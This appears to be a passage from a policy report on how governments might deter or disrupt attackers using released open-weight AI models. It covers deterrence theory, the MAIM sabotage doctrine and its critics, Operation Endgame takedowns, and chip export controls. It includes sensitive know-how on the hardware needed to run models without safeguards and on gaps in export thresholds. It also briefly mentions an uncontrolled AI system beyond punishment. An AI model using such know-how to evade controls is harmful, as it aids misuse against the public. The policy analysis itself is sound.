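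Willingness is a different problem for the other groups. American prosecutors can charge a foreign hacker at little expense and with little risk of war, but the hacker knows they cannot make an arrest in Pyongyang or Beijing. Police everywhere want to catch ransomware gangs, but some gangs live in countries that won't hand them over. Governments are clearly willing to retaliate against terrorists, but they may not be able to do anything that matters to them.

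### What the attacker has to lose

Consequences that nobody threatens can also deter governments. One is what Nye calls entanglement, where the attacker depends on its victim and would share the damage. In 2009 China's army urged the government to sell its dollar holdings to punish the United States for arming Taiwan. The central bank pointed out that this would be expensive for China too, and the government sided with the bank. An attack on the American power grid would similarly hurt any country that sells a lot to Americans. North Korea trades with hardly anyone, so entanglement restrains it much less.

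Breaking an accepted rule can also damage a government's reputation. Nye thinks a taboo against attacking certain targets, such as civilian power stations, is more practical than one against possessing certain programs, because people may use the same code either for security or as a weapon. His argument fits released models well, since having one is normal and won't damage any government's reputation.

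State-backed hackers personally risk losing the ability to travel abroad and any money they keep there. That may matter to a well-paid contractor who plans to emigrate, but it won't matter much to a career officer.

The five-person criminal gang in one of Zhang's profiles has at most $1 million, so no fine could match the $60 million punishment required in the worked case, and only prison might come close. Catching more people is more promising than lengthening sentences. If police raised the probability of catching an attacker, p, from 0.05 to 0.3, a punishment worth just over $10 million would be enough to deter the attack.

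Trager and Zagorcheva argue that threats can work against terrorists, contrary to the common view. A large attack needs leaders, financiers, people who arrange travel and equipment, and often a government that tolerates them. Some of these people are less committed than the bomber. A financier with a business and a family has a lot to lose, and governments have had some success in tracing such people when they made it a priority. A later review by the research company NSI (2024) describes how deterrence theory has broadened in the same way, from rival states to violent groups, their subgroups and their individual supporters.

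Trager and Zagorcheva also recommend punishing early steps in a plot. At that point nobody knows whether the attack will happen, so a smaller threat can have the same effect. In the worked case, if a plot has only a 3% chance of success when it has barely started, C has to exceed $6 million instead of $60 million. But early steps are hard to see, and downloading a model looks the same whether the person is planning an attack or doing homework.

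Governments can threaten the political goals of the most committed groups. In the southern Philippines, the Moro Islamic Liberation Front wanted concessions from the Philippine government and had little direct quarrel with the United States. The two governments accommodated some of its aims, then warned the group that it would lose those gains if it cooperated with al-Qaeda or its regional ally Jemaah Islamiah. Trager and Zagorcheva think this worked better than attacking every armed group at once, which gives them all a reason to help each other.

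This strategy relies on terrorists needing other people, whom a threat might scare off. A capable released model could weaken it by doing some of the work of a technician or planner. A small cell with no sponsor and no local political programme has very little that a government can threaten.

### Attackers who want death or chaos

Some scholars think terrorism has changed in a way that rules out any bargain. *Global Counterterrorism* quotes John Gearson's view that "terrorists now seem to want people dead", and that publicity is no longer their main aim. If destruction is the goal, there is no concession to offer them and no local cause to threaten.

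Trager and Zagorcheva agree that deterrence is impossible when two sides' preferences are exactly opposed. They argue that this is unusual, because terrorist groups generally have several goals and choose methods that advance them. Their claim is about groups, and they allow that individual members may be less rational. It therefore gives little reason to expect that threats of retaliation would deter a lone person who wants to harm humanity with a released AI model.

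C is close to zero for someone who expects to die, so increasing p will not help. The remaining option is to reduce q through stronger defences. Trager and Zagorcheva think denial can influence every type of terrorist, since even a person ready to die in a successful attack may not want to die in a failed one.

A more calculating group might hold back only to prepare a larger attack. Trager and Zagorcheva call this temporary deterrence and say it can favour the government, which gains time to find the group. With released models, the delay also helps the group, which may get a better model free if it waits six months.

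There is little evidence about hacking by suicidal attackers. When Nye was writing, terrorists had used the internet much more for recruitment and coordination than for destruction, though he thought criminals might sell them better tools. He also quotes Michael Hayden, a former head of the CIA, who worried less about China attacking infrastructure than about weaker "renegade" states with nothing to lose. Such a state is easier to find than a terrorist, but the threat of retaliation may still not deter it.

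Generous and colleagues also consider a powerful AI system that nobody controls. Such a system might not respond to sanctions, prosecution or force as a human enemy would. If someone lost control of a released model, governments could punish that person, but the punishment would not stop the system.

### The record of indictments and sanctions

The most encouraging case is a 2015 agreement between the United States and China. In May 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese army officers for stealing trade secrets from American companies. China responded by boycotting a joint committee on cybersecurity, and the indictment looked like a mistake. In the summer of 2015 American officials signaled that they were considering economic sanctions. That September, President Xi Jinping and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of intellectual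 property for commercial advantage. China had never before accepted that such theft was different from ordinary spying.

The pledge changed China's stated position, and Nye thinks it may also have changed China's behaviour. He cites an April 2016 report that Chinese hacking of American companies had declined, though sceptics replied that some theft continued. The pledge was narrow and did not cover ordinary espionage, so Vapor Panda's 2026 attacks on foreign ministries don't show that it failed.

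Russia's interference in the 2016 American election is harder to interpret. Obama reportedly warned President Vladimir Putin in September, and the United States sent another warning over a crisis hotline eight days before the vote. Russian hacking seemed to slow down, and the administration called this a success. Critics said the Russians had already achieved most of what they wanted. Both could be right, and no one can know what Russia would have done without the warnings.

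Deterrence has failed most clearly against North Korea. The FBI blamed a group it calls TraderTraitor for stealing $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. The FBI says the same group stole more than $6 billion from Binance on 29 October 2026, about three times what North Korean thieves probably stole in all of 2025. The group is thought to be part of Lazarus, the organisation behind the Sony attack, so more than ten years of public blame have not stopped it.

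Threats of retaliation are hard to make convincing when the president publicly doubts his own investigators. The FBI blamed North Korea for the Binance cryptocurrency theft within two weeks, but President Donald Trump then told reporters, "We don't know if it's North Korea", according to Yeni Şafak's *FBI* (2026). Kim Yo Jong, the sister of North Korea's leader, called the accusation "absurd rhetoric", according to Al-Ahed News' *North Korea Condemns US Over Binance Cryptocurrency Theft Allegations* (2026).

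The authorities did better at getting the money back. By 12 November, American officials and private companies had frozen more than $2.7 billion, and courts had authorised the Justice Department to seize or restrain over $1.2 billion of it, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOJ Seizes $1.2B From Binance Theft, Disrupts FaceStealer* (2026). Recovering the money reduces B in the formula instead of increasing C, so it works even against a regime that doesn't care about blame. But if the thieves launder the rest, they will keep more than $3 billion, and the theft will still have been very profitable.

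Further sanctions look weak compared with the expected gain from a theft. An attempt to steal $6 billion with a 0.3 chance of success has an expected value of $1.8 billion. Even if punishment were certain, it would have to cost North Korea more than that, on top of the extensive sanctions it already faces. Only a few measures could impose such a loss, and most of them would need China's help or risk war.

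AI may also make sanctions on companies less effective. The United States and others have used sanctions to make it unprofitable to sell spyware, programs for secretly monitoring phones and computers. The Atlantic Council's *Hackers using AI just found a 'zero-day.' The spyware industry is watching* warns that AI lowers spyware firms' costs, so they can survive on less revenue. The same would presumably apply to a criminal business that has replaced some of its paid hackers with a downloaded model.

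None of these cases measures deterrence properly, because attacks that someone called off usually aren't visible. Nye says that showing deterrence worked in a given case requires carefully reconstructing what would have happened otherwise, and nobody has done this for users of released models. The older record suggests that threats can change a government's behaviour when it values its trade and reputation and the threat concerns a clearly defined kind of attack. That record gives little reason to expect threats to have much effect on North Korea.

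### Declaring a response to AI-enabled attacks

In November 2026 Poland's deputy prime minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, called on Europe to build a deterrent against AI warfare similar to mutually assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine under which each side could destroy the other. "If you attack us, we will strike back," he said. He expects cyberattacks on Poland to increase tenfold in 2027 as language models become better and more widely available. Fakti.bg's *Poland calls on Europe to deter AI warfare* reports that he spoke after attacks on dozens of European supermarkets disrupted refrigerators and freezers and caused losses in the millions.

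Gawkowski also objected to the phrase "hybrid warfare". According to CursDeGuvernare's *Polonia*, NATO allies use it to avoid triggering Article 5, the treaty commitment to treat an attack on one member as an attack on all. He has a point, because attackers can exploit a vague threshold by staying just below it. But they can do the same with a precise threshold, which may also commit a government to retaliating when it would prefer not to.

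The comparison with mutually assured destruction is less convincing. Nuclear deterrence involves a handful of states that know who the others are, and a single failure of deterrence would be catastrophic. Supermarket freezers often break down, for many different reasons. Gawkowski named Russia and Belarus as countries to watch, but that does not prove that either had attacked the supermarkets. A policy of retaliation would need that proof fairly quickly.

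Tying a threat to the use of AI also makes little sense, because investigators often cannot tell which model an attacker used or how much of the work it did. Nye notes that whether a cyber operation counts as an armed attack depends on its consequences, whatever tools the attacker used. A government that threatens to retaliate against anyone who shuts down a hospital can carry out that threat without knowing whether the attacker relied on GLM-5.3, Claude or human experts.

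The American government already makes broad threats. *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (White House, 2026) promises to use "all instruments of national power" to increase the consequences aggressors face. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) notes that each of the strategy's six parts mirrors earlier government policy. Hostile governments have heard most of it before, so another general declaration would probably do little more to deter them.

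Holding states responsible for groups they shelter is more promising. In its strategy, the White House promises to deny criminals safe haven, and Ciglic wants governments to hold countries accountable for harbouring ransomware gangs. The threat would then fall on a government, which has a lot to lose, instead of on people who have little. Trager and Zagorcheva made a similar case about state sponsors of terrorism. They expected powerful countries to be able to deter sponsors from supporting large attacks, because the retaliation would also be large, but thought some sponsors could support small attacks without being punished.

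It is hard to show that the host government knew about a group and could have stopped it. One fair approach would be to give that government the names and the evidence, ask for arrests, and impose penalties if it refused. A gang that can download a released model as its main tool needs less help from its host, so there may be fewer payments, orders or shared tools to prove a link between them. The approach also fails when the host has no control over the territory, or when the attacker is living quietly in the country under attack.

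Gekker and colleagues make the most detailed proposal, a national AI deterrence strategy for the United States. It is part of their July 2026 security agenda, which draws on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and research. The agenda's summary table ranks the strategy first in importance, but its chapter heading ranks it tenth. The strategy would consist of a mostly classified document to guide officials on how to respond to different hostile acts, and a shorter public statement to warn adversaries without revealing the details.

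Independent researchers would first work out proportionate responses and check which laws allow them. Officials from the State Department, the Treasury, the intelligence agencies and other bodies would then have to agree on a policy. No office is currently responsible for organising this. Gekker and colleagues want the strategy to specify in advance how the United States will act when the accused government denies involvement, and this is probably the strategy's most useful feature. They also warn that publicly naming certain AI systems as strategic assets could advertise them as targets.

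The strategy is mainly meant to deter foreign governments from stealing closed models or sabotaging the companies and computers behind them. Someone who downloads K3.1 Pro has stolen nothing, so the threat does not apply. It could help with future models by discouraging a government from stealing a closed model and running it without safeguards. But if released models continue to follow closed ones by four to seven months, at least in hacking, even a threat that prevented all theft would keep comparable abilities from that government for only about half a year.

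## Sabotage, military force and police takedowns

A government that cannot deter an attacker may still be able to put the attacker's computers out of use. Spies can corrupt software, an air force can bomb a data centre, and police can seize servers. This can work provided someone can find the computers and the attacker cannot easily replace what is lost.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made the best-known proposal for sabotage between governments. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They worry that one country will build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and use it to dominate everyone else. They argue that its rivals would disable the project before it was finished.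 If every superpower knows that the others would do this, none has much reason to try. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

A government would escalate in steps, starting with espionage such as reading a developer's internal messages and breaking into its employees' phones. The next step would be covert sabotage, such as blackmailing an insider to tamper with the training data, or making chips fail more often than they should. The developer might not suspect anything, because training results are hard to predict even without interference. Open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or a nearby power station would follow, and then missiles, although Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes are probably unnecessary. The last step would be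 a wider conflict, with attacks on many data centres or threats to things unrelated to AI.

The threat is believable because a leading AI project is hard to hide or protect. It needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in very large buildings that give off a lot of heat. Putting the buildings underground could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and a saboteur could still bribe an employee or hack in.

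Hendrycks and colleagues set several conditions for keeping this standoff stable. Each side has to understand the steps, so that nobody mistakes an attack on a cooling system for the start of a war. Each side also needs spying or, preferably, inspections to tell dangerous projects from data centres that only run consumer services. Governments should build data centres far from cities, agree not to fortify them, and improve their cyberattacks so that they don't need bombs. Finally, dangerous AI has to stay under the control of rational actors, because a clear set of steps will do little to restrain an extremist group that has smuggled in a large stock of AI chips.

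Hendrycks and colleagues accept that this last condition excludes many dangerous people. They offer MAIM as a way to influence superpowers' intentions. For "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, they propose limiting capabilities by controlling AI chips, protecting secret weights from theft, and building safeguards into models. Someone who has downloaded Kimi K3 already has the weights and can remove the safeguards, so only the chip controls could still affect that person.

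MAIM is also poorly suited to companies like Moonshot, because a developer that gives its weights to everyone, including its rivals, is not seeking a monopoly. Sabotage could in principle delay such a company's next model, because the model exists in only a few places before release. But the saboteur would be attacking a company in a nuclear-armed country to stop it from doing something that no treaty forbids.

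### Objections and replies

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question whether the threat of sabotage would deter a determined government. They argue that a government that abandons its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. Suppose success would be worth V to that government, and rivals would stop the programme with probability d. Giving up leaves it with nothing, while carrying on has an expected value of (1 − d) × V. Even if d is 0.9, that is a tenth of V, which may still be attractive if V is enormous. The threat works only if the wasted money and the risk of a wider conflict outweigh this expected value.

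Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM would help even if the government carried on. Rivals would direct their threats at the most dangerous methods, above all "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. The government would then have a reason to choose less risky methods and would have to spend money on protection instead of research. This is a reasonable argument that MAIM would slow a rival down, but not that it would stop the rival from trying. Hendrycks and Khoja also say they do not expect any government to pursue dominance at all costs.

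A saboteur also has to know what a rival is doing. Jason Ross Arnold's commentary *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that progress towards superintelligence is harder to observe than MAIM assumes. Rehman and colleagues fear that a government with poor intelligence might attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that these problems make conflict more likely, but blame the race for superintelligence rather than MAIM. They are right that the race would be dangerous without MAIM. Still, a government that has already prepared sabotage can act more quickly on a false report, so the inspections they recommend are very important.

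There may be little time to react. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the time in most projections is months or years, and that governments could agree on an earlier limit if necessary.

Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM is less dependable than nuclear deterrence, partly because victims may not know who attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM means attacking first, so it doesn't depend on attribution as retaliation does. A developer can fear losing its project without knowing which rival would sabotage it, but after an attack it may retaliate against the wrong country.

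Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that either the United States or China could gain a decisive lead, since the two countries are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja think recursion could turn a few months' lead into an unbeatable advantage, and much of the dispute is about whether it could. Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", while Hendrycks and Khoja call them self-defence. The self-defence claim is plausible only if the rival's project threatens everyone else.

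Two of the RAND critics have proposed alternatives to MAIM. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes making the systems that support AI development more resilient. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most mental work.) This advice conflicts with MAIM, which relies on leading projects staying vulnerable. Resilience is also more useful than MAIM against terrorists and criminals, because it works whether or not the attacker is rational.

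### What Osirak and Stuxnet delayed

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Earlier attacks on nuclear programmes set them back, but none stopped a programme permanently.

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Iraq lost a possible source of plutonium for a bomb, but then put far more people and money into a secret programme to enrich uranium. Inspectors learned the programme's size only after the 1991 Gulf War. Historians disagree about whether the bombing delayed an Iraqi weapon or gave Saddam Hussein a reason to pursue one faster.

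Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet as an example of covert sabotage. This computer worm, usually attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong. It probably ruined about 1,000 of them, and Iran replaced them fairly quickly. The worm also spread to computers in other countries, where security researchers found it in 2010 and published detailed studies of how it worked. Iran later built up its own hacking forces, though it had other reasons for doing so, and they attacked American banks and the Saudi oil company Aramco. In 2026, after years of sabotage and bombing, Iran still meant to rebuild its enrichment programme, according to the Director of National Intelligence.

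A delay of a year or two can be valuable, particularly if diplomats use it well. But Iran needed time to replace its centrifuges because it had to manufacture new ones. Someone who loses a copy of K3 can download the 1.4-terabyte file again in about three hours at one gigabit per second.

### The surviving-copies problem

Suppose a model is stored at n separate sites and someone tries to destroy it at every one. At each site the model survives with probability s, regardless of what happens at the others. The chance of destroying every copy is (1 − s)^n, so the chance that at least one survives is

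1 − (1 − s)^n

With s = 0.05, each attack is 95% likely to succeed.

| Number of sites | Chance that at least one copy survives | Average number of surviving copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.5 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 5 |

An unfinished model in a single data centre is like the case in the first row, but a released model soon spreads to many more sites than the last row shows. To keep the chance that any of 100 sites survives to 5%, the attacker would have to succeed at each site about 99.95% of the time, which no air force or intelligence agency could expect to do.

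The formula also assumes that the attacker knows where all the copies are. A copy that nobody has found is certain to survive, and its owner can then replace all the others. But copies are not always independent. If one cloud company holds 50 copies and deletes them all, they count as one site. That lowers n, but thousands of people in many countries have downloaded models like K3.

A stored copy does no harm until someone runs it on suitable computers and directs it at a target. Police therefore need to count a particular group's working installations, and can ignore the thousands of copies belonging to other people. If a gang runs K3 at three sites and police have a 95% chance of shutting down each one, the chance that any survives is about 14%. Imprisoning the gang's members also prevents them from downloading another copy.

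K3 is expensive enough to run that seizing the hardware matters. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* puts the cost of suitable hardware, eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or their equivalent, at £220,000 to £260,000 to buy or £31,000 to £34,000 a month to rent. A successful ransomware gang could afford that, unlike a student with less than $1,000. If police seized the machines, the gang would lose what it paid for them, or perhaps only a month's rent if it had hired them.

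This approach is less effective against smaller models. If a model runs on a single good computer, police have less to look for, and the owner can replace the machine for a few thousand dollars. Attacking the operators also depends on where they are. In May 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that its army said Hamas hackers were using. A government could do the same to hackers in territory where it is already fighting, but bombing a building in Shanghai or St Petersburg could start a war. If the server is in Amsterdam, the Dutch police can shut it down.

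### Operation Endgame

Police have been attacking criminals' computers for years, and Operation Endgame is the largest such effort. Police and prosecutors from ten countries have worked together on it since 2022, according to Eurojust, the European Union's agency for cooperation between prosecutors. Private security companies also help.

Operation Endgame targets the suppliers that ransomware gangs use to get into victims' networks. These suppliers rent out tools such as loaders, which get onto a computer and install other harmful software, infostealers, which copy passwords, and remote access trojans, which let someone control the computer from elsewhere. Many gangs share these services, so a single action can affect all of them.

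The authorities usually act in several countries during the same week. They seize servers and internet domains, search homes, freeze cryptocurrency and arrest suspects they can reach. They also clean infected websites and pass stolen login details to services that warn the victims. When victims change their passwords, the criminals can no longer use or sell the stolen ones.

Fortune (2024) reported that police called the first round of Operation Endgame the biggest international operation yet against ransomware. The second round targeted successors to the services disrupted in the first, according to BornCity's *Operations Endgame, DanaBot-Net and Raptor disrupt infrastructure for ransomware attacks and more*. Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) gives the server and domain counts for June 2026, and Witts's *Europol, Microsoft, And Industry Partners Recover 27 Million Stolen Credentials*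 (2026) gives the amount of cryptocurrency frozen. The figures for the latest round come from Help Net Security's *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (2026) and Network Security Magazine's *Operation Endgame Takes Down Gootloader, CastleRAT and StealC Servers*.

| Round | Servers | Domains | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | More than 100 | More than 2,000 | Four arrests |
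| May 2025 | About 300 | 650 | 20 international arrest warrants, €3.5 million seized |
| November 2025 | 1,025 | 20 | One main suspect arrested in Greece |
| June 2026 | 326 | 142 | 27 million stolen data sets recovered, more than €41 million frozen |
| November 2026 | 235 | 257 | 6.4 million stolen logins recovered, no arrests announced |

The police have taken down roughly 2,000 servers in two and a half years. This count reflects police effort more than its effect on crime, because criminals can rent new servers. Uren reports that the loader Bumblebee, disrupted in May 2024, was back by October. SystemBC returned within three months and DanaBot within six. Police disrupted Bumblebee again in May 2025, so the first action had kept it away for at most about five of the preceding twelve months.

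The infostealer StealC could survive takedowns because its customers ran their own servers instead of sharing a central system. The security company ESET counted 73 groups of StealC servers, and 53 for a related service called Amadey, according to CyberInsider. Shutting down one group left the others working, as it would with copies of a model. After police acted against StealC in June 2026, its operators moved partly to a "bulletproof" host, a company that rents servers to criminals and ignores complaints. A takedown closed that host in late October.

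Dutch police kept looking for new StealC servers after the June action. By November the authorities had taken down 102 of them, and the Dutch handled 80 of those, according to Blik op Nieuws' *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk*. This continuous work is probably more useful than a week of raids, because a gang that expects to lose each new server soon after renting it has to keep spending time and money on replacements.

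Takedowns disrupt criminals' work in ways that a count of servers doesn't measure. When police shut down other services, some of the customers moved to an infostealer called Rhadamanthys. Police took that down too in November 2025, so the customers had to find another supplier and rebuild their methods around it. The security company Proofpoint, which Uren cites, says such actions also make criminals distrust each other, and that some sellers have become stricter about whom they deal with. The police encourage this distrust. Operation Endgame's *6.4 million victim datasets secured in international operation against malware networks* appears on a website where they greet suspects in Russian and ask who among them is hiding the biggest secret.

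In heise's *Operation Endgame 3*, Alon Gal of the Israeli security company Hudson Rock says that people who deal in infostealers have a high tolerance for risk and that publicity from police actions does not deter them. Uren compares takedowns to mowing a lawn because they have to be repeated. Takedowns can still be useful even if the criminals persist. Gootloader, one of the November 2026 targets, had contributed to ransomware attacks on at least 44 American victims, with losses of about $28.8 million, so interrupting it for even a few months could spare several organisations.

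Arrests probably do more lasting damage than server seizures, since a gang can replace a server much faster than a skilled programmer. They are also the hardest part of an operation. Dutch police, for example, were still investigating Gootloader's main suspect when they announced the November action. Seized servers contain records that can help police make the next arrest. Security Affairs' *Europol Disrupts StealC and Amadey Malware Infrastructure in Operation Endgame* notes that police describe gathering intelligence as one of the operation's main benefits.

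Released models could make police takedowns less effective. A gang might use one to rewrite its software after a raid and return in weeks instead of months. It might also write its own loader and stop buying from a shared supplier, leaving the police with many small targets rather than one large one. The published results of Endgame don't yet show either change. SystemBC did return within three months in 2024, but the models available then were much weaker.

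### Police powers over locally run models

Police must find a gang's AI server before they can seize it, and they need legal authority to search it. RUSI, a British defence and security research institute, argued in September 2026 that the UK should clarify how its investigatory powers apply to released models before criminals use these models routinely. Its analysis depends on who runs the model.

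A criminal can pay a hosting company to run the model, which gives investigators someone to approach. A lecture published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2026) argues that US law requires police to get a warrant for a user's prompts and the model's answers. AI companies' records can reveal a lot because people tell these systems so much. But a hosting company may not notice a crime on its own. RUSI reviewed the public documents of five prominent hosts of released models and found that none described a compulsory safety filter covering every prompt and answer. A criminal can also look for a host that doesn't use such a filter.

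If the gang runs the model on its own computers, investigators have to get the prompts from those machines. They can seize them or, in Britain, obtain a warrant for "equipment interference", which includes hacking. The government's *Equipment interference code of practice* (2025) explains how to authorise this interference, which could otherwise break the law against computer misuse or infringe human rights.

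British law can also compel companies to help. Under section 128 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, a telecommunications operator that receives an equipment interference warrant issued by a minister must take the steps it is told to. That might help with a rented server, though a firm that only rents out AI chips may not count as a telecommunications operator. The duty doesn't help with a server in a gang member's garage. A foreign company may also refuse to cooperate, or act so slowly that the gang has time to move.

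These warrants are for obtaining information, so police who want to disable a server need separate authority. Uren reports that in June 2026 a Canadian court gave the country's main intelligence service a warrant to remove malicious software from servers, home routers and other devices in Canada whose owners had been hacked. A similar warrant might let police delete a model that a gang had installed on somebody else's computers. Police would often do better to copy the server's records first, because the records may identify the gang's members and the organisations it plans to attack, and the gang can download the model again in a few hours.

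## Limiting access to computing power

A gang that loses its copy of K3 can download another in a few hours, but it still needs chips to run it. AI chips are a chokepoint, meaning a scarce input that a capability requires and only a few suppliers provide. Governments can restrict who buys or rents these chips, even after a model's weights are public. How much this hinders a hostile actor depends mainly on how many chips the model needs.

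### The chips needed to run a model

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the fast memory of AI chips. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At 4 bits each, or half a byte, they take up

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so K3, at 1,400 gigabytes, would need at least 18 of them.

The published model is slightly bigger than that. According to Moonshot's technical report, as quoted by a user on Hugging Face, the company stored most of the weights in a 4-bit format called MXFP4 and kept the rest at higher precision. NVIDIA's model description lists the same format. MXFP4 adds one 8-bit scaling number for every 32 weights, which raises the average to 4.25 bits per weight and the total to about 1.49 terabytes. The higher-precision parts bring the total to about 1.56 terabytes, according to a user's deployment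 notes on Hugging Face.

| Model | Memory for the weights | H100 chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, at half a byte per weight | 60 gigabytes | 1 |
| Kimi K3, at half a byte per weight | 1.40 terabytes | 18 |
| Kimi K3, as published | 1.56 terabytes | 20 |

People often reduce the memory a model needs by cutting its weights from 16 bits to 4. Moonshot has already done this, so an outsider has less memory left to save. Going down to 2 bits would roughly halve the memory but probably make the model noticeably worse.

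Twenty H100s are a bare minimum, because they would have only 40 gigabytes of memory left for the text the model is working on. H100s usually come eight to a server, so a realistic minimum is three servers. The newer B300 has far more memory, so one server with eight of them is enough. Someone willing to accept much slower answers could keep the weights in a server's ordinary memory.

Running thousands of agents takes far more chips than running one copy of K3. According to the hosting company Northflank, Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for serving customers and has published no minimum. One copy can handle several tasks at once, but each task takes up memory and slows the others down. Suppose, as a made-up figure, that an eight-chip server can keep 50 agents working. The real number depends on how much text each agent has to keep in memory. A campaign with 1,000 agents would then need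 20 servers, or 160 chips, and would cost between £620,000 and £680,000 a month at RUSI's rental prices. A government has a much better chance of noticing 160 chips than eight.

### Export licences

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Sellers apply for a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which considers the chip's performance, destination, buyer and intended use.

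BIS measures a chip's performance as "total processing performance" (TPP), which is roughly how many trillions of operations the chip performs per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

The licensing policy has loosened for some chips. Since January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security has considered sales to China case by case if a chip's total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The law firm Pillsbury explains that this covers Nvidia's H200 and that the US government takes a 25% fee. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) also caps the volume of these sales at 50% of US sales. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so 12 of them can hold K3. A Chinese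 company with a licence for two ordinary servers could therefore run the model legally.

The policy makes more sense as a limit on training. Developers need thousands of chips to train a leading model, and withholding the best chips makes training slower and more expensive. The policy was never likely to keep a large country from running a model on a dozen chips.

A buyer who can't get a licence can buy chips through a company in a country where sellers don't need one, then have them sent on. The paperwork lists that company and a plausible use, and the seller may believe it.

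### Smuggling

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. If the chips were H100s, even 10,000 would be enough to run 500 copies of K3.

Prosecutors have won some cases. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company.

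Investigations can be slow, as the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia, shows. BIS opened an inquiry in 2024 after seeing signs of chip diversion. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and by June Nvidia had stopped selling to the company. The Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation, which was still open in November 2026, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). Megaspeed says its business is lawful. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Singapore and Malaysia are also investigating whether companies sent on servers or chips that had passed through Malaysia.

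Fines for breaking export rules can be large. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million for shipping chip-making equipment worth $126 million to China through South Korea. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026) notes that this was the legal maximum, twice the value of the goods. For a smuggler whose profit is half the sale price, the expected fine would outweigh the profit only if the chance of receiving that fine were above 25%. Prison sentences make the risk greater for individuals. But Applied Materials made the shipments in 2021 and 2022, about four years before it agreed to pay, and several generations of released models can appear in that time.

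BIS also has limited capacity. From early 2025 to mid-2026 it seemed much less active than in the previous four years, with high staff turnover and slower licensing, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

### Renting chips abroad and the rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could rent time on chips in other countries, which was easier than smuggling. BIS had advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its export rules. Chip imports to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose sharply. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

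BIS released a rule against this on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The official text, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has three main parts:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre that remotely supplies "significant volumes of compute" to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as an online shop's, is exempt.
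- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. American-based companies are exempt if the required reports reach BIS.
- Chip factories abroad have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip they make for a designer in a restricted country doesn't need a licence.

BIS also promises to watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It might restrict imports from them or make it harder for them to buy chips.

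The threshold for "significant" is a total TPP above 12 million. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that a data centre would pass it with 758 H100s or 223 B300s. This threshold is low for training a leading model but high for running one. A data centre could rent 27 eight-chip B300 servers to a Chinese company without passing it, and those servers could run 27 copies of K3, or 1,350 agents if each server supports 50.

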